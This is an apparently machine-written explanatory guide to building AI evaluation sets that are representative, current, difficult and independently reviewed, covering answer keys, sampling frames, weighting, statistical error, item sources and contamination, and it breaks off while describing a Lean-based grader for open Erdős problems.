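# Building evaluation sets that are representative, current, difficult and independently reviewed

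## What an evaluation set is and what it has to satisfy

An evaluation set, or benchmark, is a collection of test items with a rule for scoring the answers. Developers, researchers and public bodies use them to measure what an AI system can do or how it behaves, and to compare systems. According to *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025), a review by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, the word "benchmark" comes from land surveying, where it meant a groove in a fixed surface from which surveyors measured heights. *BetterBench* (Reuel, Hardy and colleagues, 2024), an assessment of 24 AI benchmarks, adopts a definition in which a dataset and a metric become a benchmark once a community of researchers has adopted them as a shared way of comparing methods. A set that nobody else adopts can still be a good test, and the same rules of construction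 apply to it.

### The parts of one item

Suppose that a city wants to know whether a language model could draft replies for its tenants' advice office, and builds an evaluation set to find out. One invented item from that set has these parts:

| Part | In this item |
|---|---|
| Prompt | "The tenant moved out on 3 March. How much of the deposit must the landlord return, and by what date?" |
| Materials | The lease, which shows a deposit of 1,500, and the landlord's list of deductions: 210 for a broken door, 150 for cleaning, 240 for repainting |
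| Answer key | 1,140, by 2 April (the law in force allows deductions for damage and cleaning but not for ordinary wear such as faded paint, and gives the landlord 30 days) |
| Scoring rule | One point if amount and date both match, in any usual notation; otherwise none |
| Source | A letter of 2025 from the office's archive, without names, picked at random from that year's letters |
| Review record | Author, reviewers, dates, disagreements, changes to the wording |

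The review record becomes useful when two people disagree. Suppose a housing lawyer answers the item without seeing the key (a blind solve) and gets 1 April, because she counts the day of departure as the first of the 30. A second lawyer resolves the disagreement (adjudication) and confirms the key, because the law starts the count on the following day. If the law did count the day of departure, the item would have a wrong key, meaning one that marks a correct response wrong or a wrong response correct, and a model that applied the law correctly would lose the point.

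Many tasks have no answer this short. *MultiChallenge Update* (Gupta and Siegel, 2026) describes an evaluation set of long conversations. Human annotators write one yes-or-no question for each task, and a second language model reads the response and answers that question. The key is then a rubric and the grader is a model, so both need checking. Gupta and Siegel revised 54 tasks whose wording or rubric left room for interpretation. They also replaced the judging model, which raised agreement with human raters by more than five percentage points.

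*AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026), a position paper, proposes recording more than the item itself. Its archive, OpenEval, stores the original item and the input the model actually received separately, along with the model's settings, its response and the score. The archive holds more than 10.7 million responses.

### From item results to decisions

The usual score is an average over items. A model that earns the point on 612 of 1,000 items scores 61.2%, with a chance error that depends largely on the number of items. Publishers of rankings then average the scores from different sets. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models, combines results from a number of sets into one Intelligence Index, an average of four equally weighted categories.

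An average score can hide why models differ. In one OpenEval analysis, the 1,000 items of a set on basic deduction fell into three clusters, mainly according to their answers: sheep in one, wolf in another, mouse or cat in the third. The models apparently differed partly in how much they favoured certain animals, which a total score would not show. The score also depends on more than the model. *Benchmark Contamination* (2026) lists five factors: the system, the software that runs the test, the effort put into getting the best out of the system, the population sampled, and whether the system was trained on the items. The paper adds that evaluators commonly publish only the model and the score.

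Developers use evaluation scores to decide whether a model is ready for release and then to advertise it. They also spend money to get high scores; Eriksson and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI paid hundreds of thousands of dollars for the computing behind a high score on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles. Researchers use scores to see which methods work. For regulators, a score can have legal weight, since the EU AI Act refers to benchmarks in its accuracy requirements for high-risk systems and in its rules for classifying general-purpose models with systemic risk. In the United States, NIST, the federal standards institute, has an agreement with the government's purchasing agency to support evaluation during procurement.

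Official guidance mostly covers what to do after an evaluation set has been built. NIST's January 2026 draft, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, covers choosing benchmarks, running them and reporting the results. Singapore AISI's *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) expressly excludes how evaluators should build their own benchmarks.

### The four demands

A set is representative when its items have a known relation to the target population, which is all the tasks or situations that someone wants to draw a conclusion about from the score. For the city, that population is the letters tenants actually send, including the confused ones. The simplest way for builders to fail this requirement is to use whatever material is at hand. Eriksson and colleagues report a finding that more than 70% of the benchmark datasets in prominent computer-vision papers came from other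 domains, and they describe sets that use English-language material to represent culture as a whole.

An evaluation set is current when the facts, tools and uses that its items assume still hold on the day of the test. In *When Benchmarks Age*, Jiang, Chang and colleagues (2025) compared the answer keys for time-sensitive questions in five popular factual sets with answers retrieved from the web in July 2025. Among these questions, the share with outdated keys ran from 24% in Natural Questions to 64% in BoolQ, both of which date from 2019. These figures are rough because the retrieval was wrong in about one case in ten.

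Difficulty depends on the systems being tested. The items must be hard enough that those systems differ in how many they solve, and the difficulty must come from the task rather than from unclear questions. RealToxicityPrompts, which measures how readily models produce toxic text, could no longer distinguish between versions of GPT by 2023, according to the OpenEval paper, yet researchers kept using it widely beyond 2024.

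In an independent review, people who did not write the items, and who gain nothing from a high or low score, check the questions, answer keys and scoring. Outsiders often lack the means to do this. Of the 24 benchmarks that Reuel and colleagues assessed, 17 had no easy-to-run script for reproducing the published results, and another 4 had scripts for only some of the results.

### Where the demands collide

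Selecting for difficulty raises the share of faulty items. Suppose 50 of 1,000 draft items have wrong answer keys, and a failure screen keeps only the items that a strong model gets wrong. If the model solves 80% of the 950 sound items, 190 of them survive. Nearly all of the 50 faulty items survive too, because a correct answer to them is marked wrong. The faulty share rises from 5% to about 21%. Real sets use such screens. Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions across many fields, consists of questions that, according to *Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation* (2026), every model tested at release got wrong. The problem can also arise without a formal screen. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) cites SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks from real software projects, where OpenAI found that many of the frequently failed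 tasks had tests that rejected working solutions.

Keeping test items secret stops web crawlers from collecting them for training, but it also prevents most outsiders from checking them. Testing organisations have lately moved towards secrecy. Artificial Analysis (2026) gave held-out sets more weight in its index in September, to prevent gaming, and NIST has launched a programme that tests models on blind data, as PYMNTS reported in *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. OpenEval argues that openness does less harm than people fear, because developers who know which items exist can filter them out of their training data, and the makers of a set can limit access to verified users or publish items after an embargo. However, filtering depends on developers' goodwill. Reuel and colleagues note that nobody can force a developer to respect a canary string, a marker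 text that identifies test material so that developers can exclude it. An embargo is more reliable, but it delays outside review until after the scores have been used.

Finally, renewing an evaluation set makes it harder to compare results over time, a drawback Reuel and colleagues acknowledge even though they say sets with changing items may cope better with ageing. When Artificial Analysis replaced three older tests in version 4.0 of its index, the top score fell from 73 to 50, according to The Decoder's *New Artificial Analysis benchmark*, although no model had become worse. One partial solution is to keep some anchor items unchanged in both versions, but those items then have the longest exposure. Another is to rerun older models on the new version while they are still available.

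### Saturation, staleness and contamination

All three make a score less informative, which is probably why people confuse them.

- Saturation is the loss of power to tell leading systems apart, with scores near the top of what the set allows. On AIME 2025, a school mathematics competition, GPT-5.2 scored 96.88% and Gemini 3 Pro Preview 96.68%, as *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* records.
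- Staleness is the loss of fit because facts, tools or uses have changed. The key in SelfAware, a set from 2023, still gives China as the most populous country; the answer is now India.
- Contamination is the presence of test items, their solutions or close copies in a model's training data. The city posts the deposit item with its key on a web page, and a developer's crawler picks it up.

Contamination raises scores, while staleness lowers them, especially for systems whose answers are most up to date. On the time-sensitive questions that Jiang and colleagues examined, GPT-4o-mini gave an up-to-date answer that was marked wrong against the key in 17% to 24% of cases, depending on the set, compared with 9% to 15% for the older and smaller Llama-2-7B. When a set is both stale and contaminated, a model can score a point by reproducing a memorised answer that is no longer true.

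Akhtar and colleagues observe that when scores on a valid evaluation set saturate, meaning they cluster at the top of the scale, the systems may have mastered the task. They reserve the term "stagnation" for cases where the leading models' scores cluster well below the top. A new kind of model may then spread the scores out again.

A remedy for one problem does not fix the others. Harder items address saturation but do not correct outdated answer keys. Keeping items private guards against contamination, but Akhtar and colleagues found private sets about as saturated as public ones. That comparison is weak because only 4 of their 60 sets were private. Systems that can search the web may also find a solution during the test, and *Benchmark Contamination* points out that surveys of training data miss this form of contamination.

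### How sets are overtaken and replaced

In the early years of deep learning, a single evaluation set could guide research for years; *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) gives MNIST (handwritten digits) and ImageNet (photographs) as examples. MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions across academic subjects, was the dominant general benchmark for language models through 2023, until the leading models consistently scored above 90%. Later sets were designed to be harder. These included GPQA, which has expert-level science questions, then MMLU-Pro in 2024 and Humanity's Last Exam in 2025. LiveBench instead adds new problems every month.

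Artificial Analysis has already dropped some of the replacements. It removed MMLU-Pro in version 4.0, and in September 2026 it dropped GPQA Diamond, a selection from GPQA, as saturated. ARC-AGI-3, which appeared in March 2026, puts systems into small games without instructions. Every leading model scored below 1% at its release, as reported in The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. By July GPT-5.6 had reached 7.8%, up from its predecessor's 0.43% three months earlier, according to Alberto's newsletter commentary *OpenAI GPT-5.6*.

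*Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* says the cycle now takes months, though this is more an impression than a measurement. Akhtar and colleagues found that 43% of the sets released within the past two years were already saturated, against 55% of those older than five years, a difference that was not statistically significant. New sets evidently saturate quickly, but the figures come from a single point in time and cannot show how quickly the older sets had saturated at the same age.

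There are still good reasons to expect a shorter cycle. Models improve quickly, and developers work towards fixed, well-known targets. Public items end up in training data. Small sets stop distinguishing between models early, and among the 60 sets, larger ones tended to be less saturated. Some sets also start too easy. If the best model scores 80% at launch, there is little room left for improvement. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* recommends a starting score between 0.1% and 10%, but following that advice brings back the problem of faulty items.

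### The order of work

Reuel and colleagues divide the life of a benchmark into design, implementation, documentation, maintenance and retirement. Their criteria thin out towards the end: Stanford HAI's *What Makes a Good AI Benchmark?* (2024) counts 14 for design, 3 for maintenance and none for retirement, which the authors could not assess on benchmarks still in use. For someone who has to build a set, it helps to divide the early work more finely and to plan the end from the start:

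1. State which decision the score will inform, define the target population, and find a concrete list or source (the sampling frame) from which to draw items.
2. Choose where the items come from, for instance expert authors or records of real work, and draw or write them so that they cover the population.
3. Write the key, the scoring rule and the source note for each item together with the prompt.
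4. Try the items on current systems, and find out why the hard ones are hard before keeping them.
5. Have experts solve the items blind, settle disagreements by adjudication, and correct or drop what fails. Where software tests do the grading, check that they accept every correct solution.
6. Give the set to reviewers who have no stake in the scores, and publish what they found.
7. Decide which items to publish and which to hold out, and who may see the latter.
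8. Recheck keys on a fixed schedule and renew items, with anchor items to link the versions.
9. Retire the set when it no longer separates the systems that matter or no longer fits its purpose, by criteria written down before the first release.

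## Defining the target and drawing a representative sample

The city with the tenants' advice office wants to know whether a model can draft usable replies to letters from tenants, but this goal is too vague to guide the choice of items. The letters could include or exclude those in foreign languages, and a usable reply could be one that a caseworker sends unchanged or one that saves her ten minutes. Each reading requires different items and perhaps gives a different score, so the city has to define both terms before it collects any.

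### Writing down what the set measures

Psychologists cannot observe intelligence directly, so they set tasks and treat the answers as evidence. Construct validity is the degree to which a score supports claims about what the tester wants to measure. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) apply this idea to language models and separate the phenomenon, the task that stands for it, the metric that scores the task, and the claim people make from the result. In GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to answer word problems, and the metric is an exact match with the answer key. A model that reasons well but makes a multiplication error loses the point. A reader may also read too much into the score and make a claim about logical reasoning in general. Bean and colleagues consider GSM8K generally valid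 for school mathematics but want more clarity about any broader claim.

A working definition specifies what the evaluation covers, what it leaves out and which parts need separate scores. The city might write: "Given a tenant's letter and its attachments, draft a reply that states the legal position correctly and names the next step. Telephone calls fall outside." The parts to score separately are finding the facts, applying the law and writing plainly. Where experts dispute a concept, Bean and colleagues suggest also listing what does not count. A definition of reasoning, for example, would exclude repeating a memorised answer. Builders also have to avoid testing abilities they do not mean to measure. About a fifth of the sets in the review required a structured output format such as JSON, which a model can get wrong even when its answer is correct. Testing the format separately, or allowing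 retries, shows how much of a low score comes from formatting errors.

To find out how often builders follow such rules, Bean and colleagues started with 46,114 papers published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading machine-learning and language-processing conferences. A keyword search cut these to 2,189, and screening by GPT-4o mini cut them to 522. A group of 29 experts read those and kept the 445 that introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark. One expert coded each paper, using a fixed questionnaire about its phenomenon, task, metric and claims.

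More than a fifth of the papers did not define what they measured. Of the definitions given, 47.8% were of a contested concept such as harmlessness, so only about 41% of all the sets had a widely accepted definition. In 12.3% of cases the builders took all their items from material that was easy to get (convenience sampling), and another 27.0% did so in part. Only 17.1% drew any items at random. Just over half of the papers offered evidence that their benchmark was valid, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models.

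These percentages are approximate. When a second expert coded 46 of the papers, agreement averaged 0.524 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Whether a concept is "contested" is a matter of judgement. The review also misses evaluation sets that companies released without peer review.

Convenience sampling matters because ready-made material reflects the purposes it was made for. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, an exam that students take without calculators. Its examiners choose numbers that are easy to work with by hand, so a model's score does not predict how accurately it calculates with awkward numbers.

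The review ends with eight recommendations, each with a checklist. Builders should define the phenomenon they want to measure, measure only that, and draw items that represent the task. They should acknowledge the limits of reused data, prepare for contamination, compare models statistically, analyse the errors models make, and explain why the score reflects the phenomenon. Bean and colleagues do not expect every evaluation set to meet every point, but they ask builders to explain any they skip.

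### From population to sampling frame

The city's target population is the letters that tenants will send next year, so no list of it exists yet. Its sampling frame is the 2025 archive, and the city can document how the two differ. The archive leaves out people who gave up before writing, and it predates any change in the law.

A sampling frame is harder to find for broader targets. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) created *GDPval* to measure how well models perform economically valuable work. They started with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP, and within each sector looked for the five mostly digital occupations with the highest total wages. They used GPT-4o to label each occupation's tasks, as listed in the US Department of Labor's O*NET database, as digital or not. An occupation qualified if at least 60% of its tasks were digital, weighted by relevance,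 importance and frequency. OpenAI, which built the set, describes the 60% threshold as a starting point for the first version. The procedure produced 44 occupations, whose members together earn about $3 trillion a year.

Official lists don't cover individual pieces of work. O*NET, for example, describes in general terms what accountants do, but nobody has a register of the work they did last year from which to draw a random sample. Patwardhan and colleagues therefore recruited practitioners with at least four years' experience (the average was 14), accepted fewer than a tenth of the applicants, and asked them to build tasks from their own work. Each task consists of a request, often with reference files, and a finished product such as a report or a spreadsheet. The full set has 1,320 tasks, 30 for each occupation, and a public subset has 220, five for each.

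Every task went through at least three reviews, and five on average. A generalist checked it against the project's rules. A member of the occupation judged whether it was typical and whether a colleague could do it with the material supplied. Another expert then worked with the author until the task met the standard. Most of the reviewers came from the pool of authors, so the two groups probably shared a view of typical work. Raters gave the tasks an average of 4.43 out of 5 for representativeness.

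Anyone can repeat GDPval's systematic choice of sectors and occupations, but its choice of tasks depends on judgement. Its coverage depends on how finely one divides the work. The public subset touches 26 of O*NET's 41 general work activities (63%), but only 208 of the 1,470 specific tasks listed for the occupations (14%). The abstract's claim that GDPval covers the majority of work activities refers to the general activities.

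GDPval leaves out physical work and work that needs tacit knowledge, personal data, proprietary software or communication with other people. Each task is a single request with its context supplied, whereas at work people often have to find out what the task is. Patwardhan and colleagues tested part of this gap by cutting the prompts to 42% of their length on average, and GPT-5 did worse. Epoch AI's *What do economic value benchmarks tell us* describes GDPval's realism as doubly limited, because the tasks are self-contained and the model has no messy environment to navigate. In the conference version of the paper, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2026) describe the target as economically valuable "knowledge-work tasks", which fits the sample better than the broader "tasks" in the earlier version's abstract.

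*Joules-to-GDP* (2026) describes GDPWorks, which adds 83 tasks from 36 occupations that GDPval lacks, including environmental scientists and purchasing managers. The paper states that GDPWorks is not a GDP-weighted sample.

### How existing sets compare with real work and real use

*How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues, 2026) compared 43 benchmarks for AI agents, containing 72,342 tasks, with the US labour market. A language model matched a sample of the tasks to O*NET's occupations and activities. Two people checked 90 of the matches and agreed with about nine in ten. The tasks cluster heavily in computing and mathematics, a field with 7.6% of US employment. Management, where 88% of the work is digital, accounts for 1.4% of the examples, and legal work, where 70% is digital, accounts for 0.3%. Few tasks involve dealing with other people,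 which is part of most jobs. Of the benchmarks compared, GDPval had the broadest coverage despite its small size.

Wang and colleagues attribute the pattern mainly to builders' preference for fields where they can state a task briefly and check the result automatically. That is plausible, but employment is only one possible yardstick. If most people who use agents today are programmers, a set made up mostly of programming tasks may represent current use quite well but the labour market badly. *JobBench* (2026) criticises workplace benchmarks for following economic value, and builds on a survey in which more than 1,500 US workers reported which tasks they would like to hand over. Workers may not want to delegate a task even if it is well paid and common. The choice between wages, headcount, current use and workers' wishes depends on the decision the score will inform, and cannot be settled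 by statistics.

In *LLM Benchmark-User Need Misalignment for Climate Change*, Liu, Xie and Jiang (2026) compared about 6,000 climate questions that users had asked chatbots with ClimaQA, a benchmark of about 3,000 questions that language models had generated from textbooks. The share of questions on atmospheric science was about 63 percentage points higher in ClimaQA than among users' questions. About 60% of ClimaQA's questions asked for a fact, roughly 40 points more than among users' questions. Users more often wanted advice or help with a piece of writing. They also asked about climate policy and the energy transition, which ClimaQA barely covers.

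Liu and colleagues then found that the imbalance of topics did not explain the other differences, since the benchmark still leaned towards facts and short answers within atmospheric science alone. Correcting only the mix of topics would therefore still leave the wrong kinds of question. A language model assigned the labels, and half of the user questions came from a single French service, but the topic mix was very similar across all three sources.

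*Evaluating LLM Metrics Through Real-World Capabilities* (2025) covers general use. It derives six common uses of LLMs from surveys and usage logs, such as summarising, reviewing someone's work and putting data in order, and identifies suitable existing benchmarks for only four of the six.

Evaluation sets increasingly cover professional work. *What Do We Expect from LLMs?* (Wang, 2026) mapped 14,767 papers that introduced or updated evaluation sets. The share dealing with finance and business rose from 6.1% in the first eight months of 2024 to 11.6% in the same months of 2026. The share dealing with law and public policy rose from 2.7% to 3.8%, still far below software at 19.7%. A language model assigned these labels, and nobody measured how accurate they were.

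### Strata, quotas and weights

A random sample from the frame resembles it on average, but a sample of a few hundred items can include almost none from a small group. Builders therefore divide the frame into non-overlapping groups, called strata, and set a quota of items for each. Strata are useful when scores are likely to differ between groups or when somebody needs a separate result for a group. The city might use deposits, repairs, rent increases and evictions as its strata and draw items at random within each.

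The total score is then the average of the stratum scores, weighted by each stratum's share of the target population rather than its share of the items. Omitting the weights can change the result substantially. Suppose people use a model for writing 60% of the time, coding 30% and mathematics 10%, but the set is 10% writing, 30% coding and 60% mathematics because mathematics items are easy to grade. Without the weights, mathematics would count for 60% of the total score instead of 10%.

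| Stratum | Share of use | Share of items | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing | 60% | 10% | 60% | 80% |
| Coding | 30% | 30% | 80% | 80% |
| Mathematics | 10% | 60% | 95% | 75% |
| Average over items | | | 87% | 77% |
| Weighted by use | | | 69.5% | 79.5% |

Model A is ten points ahead on the plain average, but ten points behind when scores are weighted by use, which gives it 0.6 × 60 + 0.3 × 80 + 0.1 × 95 = 69.5%.

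*A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) recommends this correction, using weights from usage logs or similar records. If there are no such records, it suggests publishing a measure of how widely scores vary between domains, so that readers at least know the average may not describe their own use.

Weighting after the fact cannot fill an empty stratum, so no weight would turn ClimaQA into a test of questions about energy policy. It also reduces precision. If the set in the table has 1,000 items, only 100 of them concern writing, and most of the uncertainty in the weighted score comes from those 100. Model A's 69.5% then has a standard error of about 3.0 points. With quotas proportional to use (600, 300 and 100 items), the error would be 1.4 points. The builder would need more than four times as many items to reach that with the original mix.

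Items can also be unevenly spread within a stratum. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) points out that when many items bunch at one level of difficulty, that level dominates the total. A real improvement that falls in a gap in the range may leave the score unchanged. Near-duplicates have a similar effect. In experiments for *The Flaw of Averages* (2025), researchers removed overly similar items, taking more from the more lopsided sets. Afterwards, the scores in individual subdomains were often closer to the overall average, so the average described them better. Scores on sets that were already balanced hardly changed, though those sets had also lost few items. Evening out a set this way is still a choice of weights, and equal weights suit only users whose needs are evenly spread.

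### The number of items

Even a perfectly drawn sample gives a score with some chance error. For items that are either right or wrong, the standard error of a score p on n items is

SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

The error is largest at a score of 50%. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side.

| Items | Standard error at 50% | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 43 | 7.6 points | 35% to 65% |
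| 295 | 2.9 points | 44% to 56% |
| 1,000 | 1.6 points | 47% to 53% |

Halving the standard error takes four times as many items, and this applies separately to each stratum with a published result. GDPval's public subset has five tasks per occupation, and the paper reports results for individual occupations. At a win rate of 50%, five tasks give a standard error of up to 22 percentage points. The full set's 30 tasks per occupation would reduce it to at most 9. Several people graded each answer, which removes some of the noise but does not make five tasks typical of an occupation.

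The formula assumes that the items were drawn independently from the population, as Miller (2024) states in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*. When the sample is skewed, the error bar measures only random sampling error. In the example above, model A's 87% on 1,000 items has a standard error of about one point, but it is 17.5 points from the score that matters to users. Adding more items of the same kind would shrink the error bar without reducing the bias.

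Related items provide less information than the same number of independent items. Suppose the city asks five questions about each of 200 letters. If a model misreads a letter, it probably gets several of the five wrong, so a second question about the same letter adds less information than a question about a new one. If all five answers were always right or wrong together, the set would effectively have 200 observations, not 1,000. For n items in groups of m, with a correlation of ρ between results in the same group, the effective number of items is roughly n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ). With a correlation of 0.5, the city's 1,000 items provide as much information as about 333 independent ones, and the standard error for a score of 50% rises from 1.6 to 2.7 percentage points.

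Miller measured the effect on real sets. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages. Treating the questions as independent gave a standard error of 0.44 points. Allowing for the shared passages raised it to 1.34, about the same as for 1,000 unrelated questions. For MGSM, which has 250 mathematics problems, each in ten languages, the error rose from 0.86 to 1.62 points. On RACE-H, another reading test, it barely changed. A builder with a fixed budget should therefore usually collect more letters and ask fewer questions about each.

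Most users of a set want to compare models, and a comparison can be more precise than either score. When two models answer the same items, they tend to find the same ones hard, and that shared part cancels out if the analyst works with the difference on each item. Miller gives a formula for the number of items needed to detect a given difference:

n = (z_α/2 + z_β)² × (ω² + σ_A²/K_A + σ_B²/K_B) / δ²

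δ is the smallest difference worth detecting. The two z values depend on the tolerated risks of a false alarm and a miss, and are 1.96 and 0.84 for risks of 5% and 20%. ω² is the variance across items of the true difference between the models. The σ² terms are the variance of each model's score when it answers the same item repeatedly, and K is the number of times it answers. With δ at 3 points, ω² at 1/9 and no variation between repeated answers, the formula gives 969 items. Miller derives from this the rule of thumb that new sets should have at least 1,000 items.

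That result depends heavily on the assumption of no variation. If each model answers each item once, and σ² is 1/6 as in another of Miller's examples, the same formula gives about 3,900 items. Having each model answer ten times reduces this to about 1,260. Repeated runs can therefore replace many new items, but not all of them, because repetition does not reduce ω². For a set of 198 items, going from one answer to ten lowers the smallest detectable difference from about 13 points to 7.5.

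Published rankings often ignore this. *evalci* (2026) introduces a software library for such calculations. It also reanalyses a public comparison of models and finds that a third of the gaps between neighbouring ranks are not statistically significant.

### Sets that are unrepresentative on purpose

A random sample of ordinary use can contain too few rare but serious cases to show how well a model handles them. Suppose one letter in 200 comes from a tenant who faces eviction within days, and a wrong answer could lead to a family losing its home. A random sample of 1,000 letters would contain only about five of these. It would be better for the city to collect 200 such letters and report the results separately. If the model fails on 10% of them, the city can say that it fails on about one urgent eviction letter in ten. Before adding this figure to the general score, the city must weight it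 by how often such letters arrive. The weighted figure is one failure per 2,000 of all letters, which helps in planning caseworkers' time but doesn't measure the harm each failure does.

*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) applies this weighting to harmful requests. On the benchmark it examines, models refused at broadly similar rates across categories of harm. The paper describes this uniformity as an artefact of the benchmark's design, and multiplies the share of requests that a model did not refuse by how often people make such requests in practice. The weighted figures are better estimates of how often harm might occur, but they do not rank categories by severity, since a rare category can be the gravest.

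Tests of frontier ability also depart from ordinary use because their tasks are chosen to be hard. According to Epoch AI, experts devised the tasks in APEX-Agents, a set from banking, consulting and corporate law, and optimised them to be hard for models. A system that scores 30% has solved 30% of these tasks, which does not mean that it can do 30% of a consultant's work. A system that scores zero might still be competent at most of that work. The set can show that a system is able to do certain things at all, and which of several systems gets further on the same hard tasks. In tests of dangerous abilities, the decision may depend on a single well-documented success.

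In all these cases, the claim has to match the rule the builder used to select the items. The city could report a 10% failure rate on urgent eviction letters drawn at random from the archives of 2020 to 2025, and readers would know what the number covers.

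## Choosing where the items come from

Once the city has set its strata and quotas, it needs letters to fill them. It could take letters from its archive, pay housing lawyers to write new ones, or have a language model generate a few hundred in an afternoon. Even on the same topic, letters from these sources would differ in how reliable their answer keys are, how likely a model is to have seen them in training, and how much they cost.

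### Experts, examinations and public records

Commissioning items from experts gives the builder the most control. The builder writes a specification, the experts write items and answer keys to fit it, and others check the result, as with GDPval's 1,320 work tasks. The items start out unseen, and their authors can explain the keys. But a small group of authors has a limited range of ideas, and writers paid by the item tend to reuse patterns that worked.

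Human authorship does not guarantee valid items either. *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?* (Gill, Ravichander and Marasović, 2025) reports that 16 language-processing researchers judged questions written by crowdworkers for two well-regarded reading sets. They accepted 78% of the questions from DROP, which requires reasoning about quantities, and 58% of those from CondaQA, which tests whether a reader understands negation. The samples had only about 30 questions each, and the researchers were generally stricter than one of the paper's authors.

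Exam and competition questions are easy to copy and come with official answer keys that many candidates have had reason to challenge. Exam boards usually publish the solutions as well, so later models have probably trained on them. Examiners also set the difficulty for people. *Measuring the Partial-Credit Gap* (2026) describes a set made from 18 Vietnamese exams. Candidates found the 2025 mathematics exam the hardest, averaging 4.78 out of 10, while the open model Qwen3.5-27B scored a perfect 10 on it. Across the 18 exams, the ranking by candidates' marks had almost no correlation with the ranking by Qwen3.5-27B's marks (0.04), while the rankings for Qwen3.5-27B and GPT-5.5 agreed closely (0.86). Eighteen exams are too few to rule out a weak link, and memorised solutions may have helped the models, but how hard students find an exam is evidently a poor guide to how hard models will find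 it.

Items can come from public records of real work, such as code repositories, court judgments and planning files. SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks from open-source software projects. Each task gives the model a reported fault and the code from that time, and the project's own tests are the answer key. The records are free, but the original fix is usually public too, and tests written for one fix may reject another that works. Public records also leave out what people do in private. Tribunal decisions would give the city authoritative answer keys, but they would not cover the disputes that landlords and tenants settle by letter.

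### Logs of real users

Logs record what people ask, in their own words and with their mistakes. They are the closest thing to a sampling frame for a chatbot already in use. WildBench, for example, has 1,024 tasks selected from more than a million conversations that people let researchers collect in return for free access to a chatbot.

That exchange is one way to obtain consent. People write to a chatbot or an advice office for help, and permission to store a message for that purpose does not obviously cover using it in a test or publishing it. It is easiest to ask beforehand, with separate questions about internal use, sharing with the companies under test, and publication. Those who agree may differ from those who refuse. A tenant facing eviction has more reason to refuse than one asking about a dripping tap, so the city should compare the topics of the letters it has permission to use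 with those of the whole archive.

Deleting names is not enough to remove personal data, because a letter that mentions a nurse with twins on the top floor of a particular building still identifies her. Software finds names, addresses and account numbers fairly well, but a person has to look for combinations of details like these. Replacing details is usually better than blacking them out, because a letter full of gaps no longer reads like a letter. Replacements can change the correct answer, however, so the key has to be written, or at least rechecked, after the personal data has been removed. For example, if the city changes the moving-out date in its deposit item from 3 March to 3 April, the deadline for returning the deposit moves from 2 April to 3 May.

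Logs have no answer keys. They contain the system's reply, which may be wrong, and sometimes a thumbs-up from a user who could not tell whether the reply was correct. Experts have to write the keys afterwards, so an evaluation set built from logs can cost nearly as much as a commissioned one.

The hardest problem to correct is that people ask a system for what they expect it to do well. If a chatbot keeps getting rent calculations wrong, users take them elsewhere, and such calculations become rare in the log. A set drawn from that log would contain few of the tasks the system fails at. Logs also miss people who do not use the system. Finally, a company may have trained its models on its own logs, which would give those models an advantage on a set built from the same logs.

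### Older sets, translated or revised

Translation is a quick way to get a set in a new language. For MGSM, translators put 250 problems from GSM8K into ten languages. Scores are comparable across languages because every language has the same problems. But errors in the answer key carry over, so one wrong answer in the original becomes ten in the translations. Exposure to the original problems also carries over, because the numbers in an arithmetic problem stay the same and a model that has memorised the English solution may recognise them.

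Translated items also keep the concerns of the people who wrote the originals. If the city had its English letters translated into Turkish, it could test whether a model answers the same question equally well in both languages. But to learn what Turkish-speaking tenants ask about, such as whether a contract they signed without understanding it is binding, it would need letters from those tenants.

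Revision can make an old set useful again. One method is to edit an item slightly so that the correct answer changes, and give credit only if the model gets every version in the group right. A model that relies on a memorised answer or a superficial cue then fails. Gill and colleagues report that OpenAI's o3-mini scored 84.3 out of 100 on the original DROP questions but got every version right in only 53.5% of the groups. Part of that drop comes from the stricter rule, which lowers everyone's score. On CondaQA, a dataset built with such groups from the start, people's scores fell by about 10 points under the stricter rule, while o3-mini's fell by about 26.

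A revision can also change an item's form. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a review of psychological testing of language models, mentions researchers who turned statements from self-report questionnaires into requests for advice, which are closer to what chatbot users write.

### Unsolved research problems

A model cannot have memorised the answer to a question that nobody has solved. The mathematician Paul Erdős left hundreds of such questions. Thomas Bloom's website lists 1,217 of his problems, of which 652 were still open in August 2026. AI companies had announced solutions to several, but had not disclosed how many problems they had tried. To obtain a proper success rate, the research institute Epoch AI built a set with fixed problems and a fixed budget, as described in *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026).

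Bloom picked the open problems he considered most interesting and difficult, and included only those for which a human solution would merit a paper in a high-level journal. This gave 65 problems, stated as 68 conjectures. He calls the choice "very personal and subjective", and it does lean towards his own interests, with seven problems on Sidon sets, which are sets of numbers whose pairwise sums are all different. An earlier project tried all 353 Erdős statements available in a suitable format and resolved nine. Some of the nine were minor variants, so the count is a poor measure of how significant the solved problems were.

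With no answer key, the grading rule must be able to recognise a correct solution that nobody has seen before. The set states each conjecture in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. A model has to submit a complete Lean proof of the conjecture or of its negation, so even a false conjecture can be solved. A program called Comparator then does the following:

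1. It compiles the submission in an isolated environment, so that hidden code cannot change the verdict.
2. It confirms that the submission proves exactly the stated conjecture, with all definitions unchanged.
3. It rejects any assumption beyond Lean's three standard axioms.
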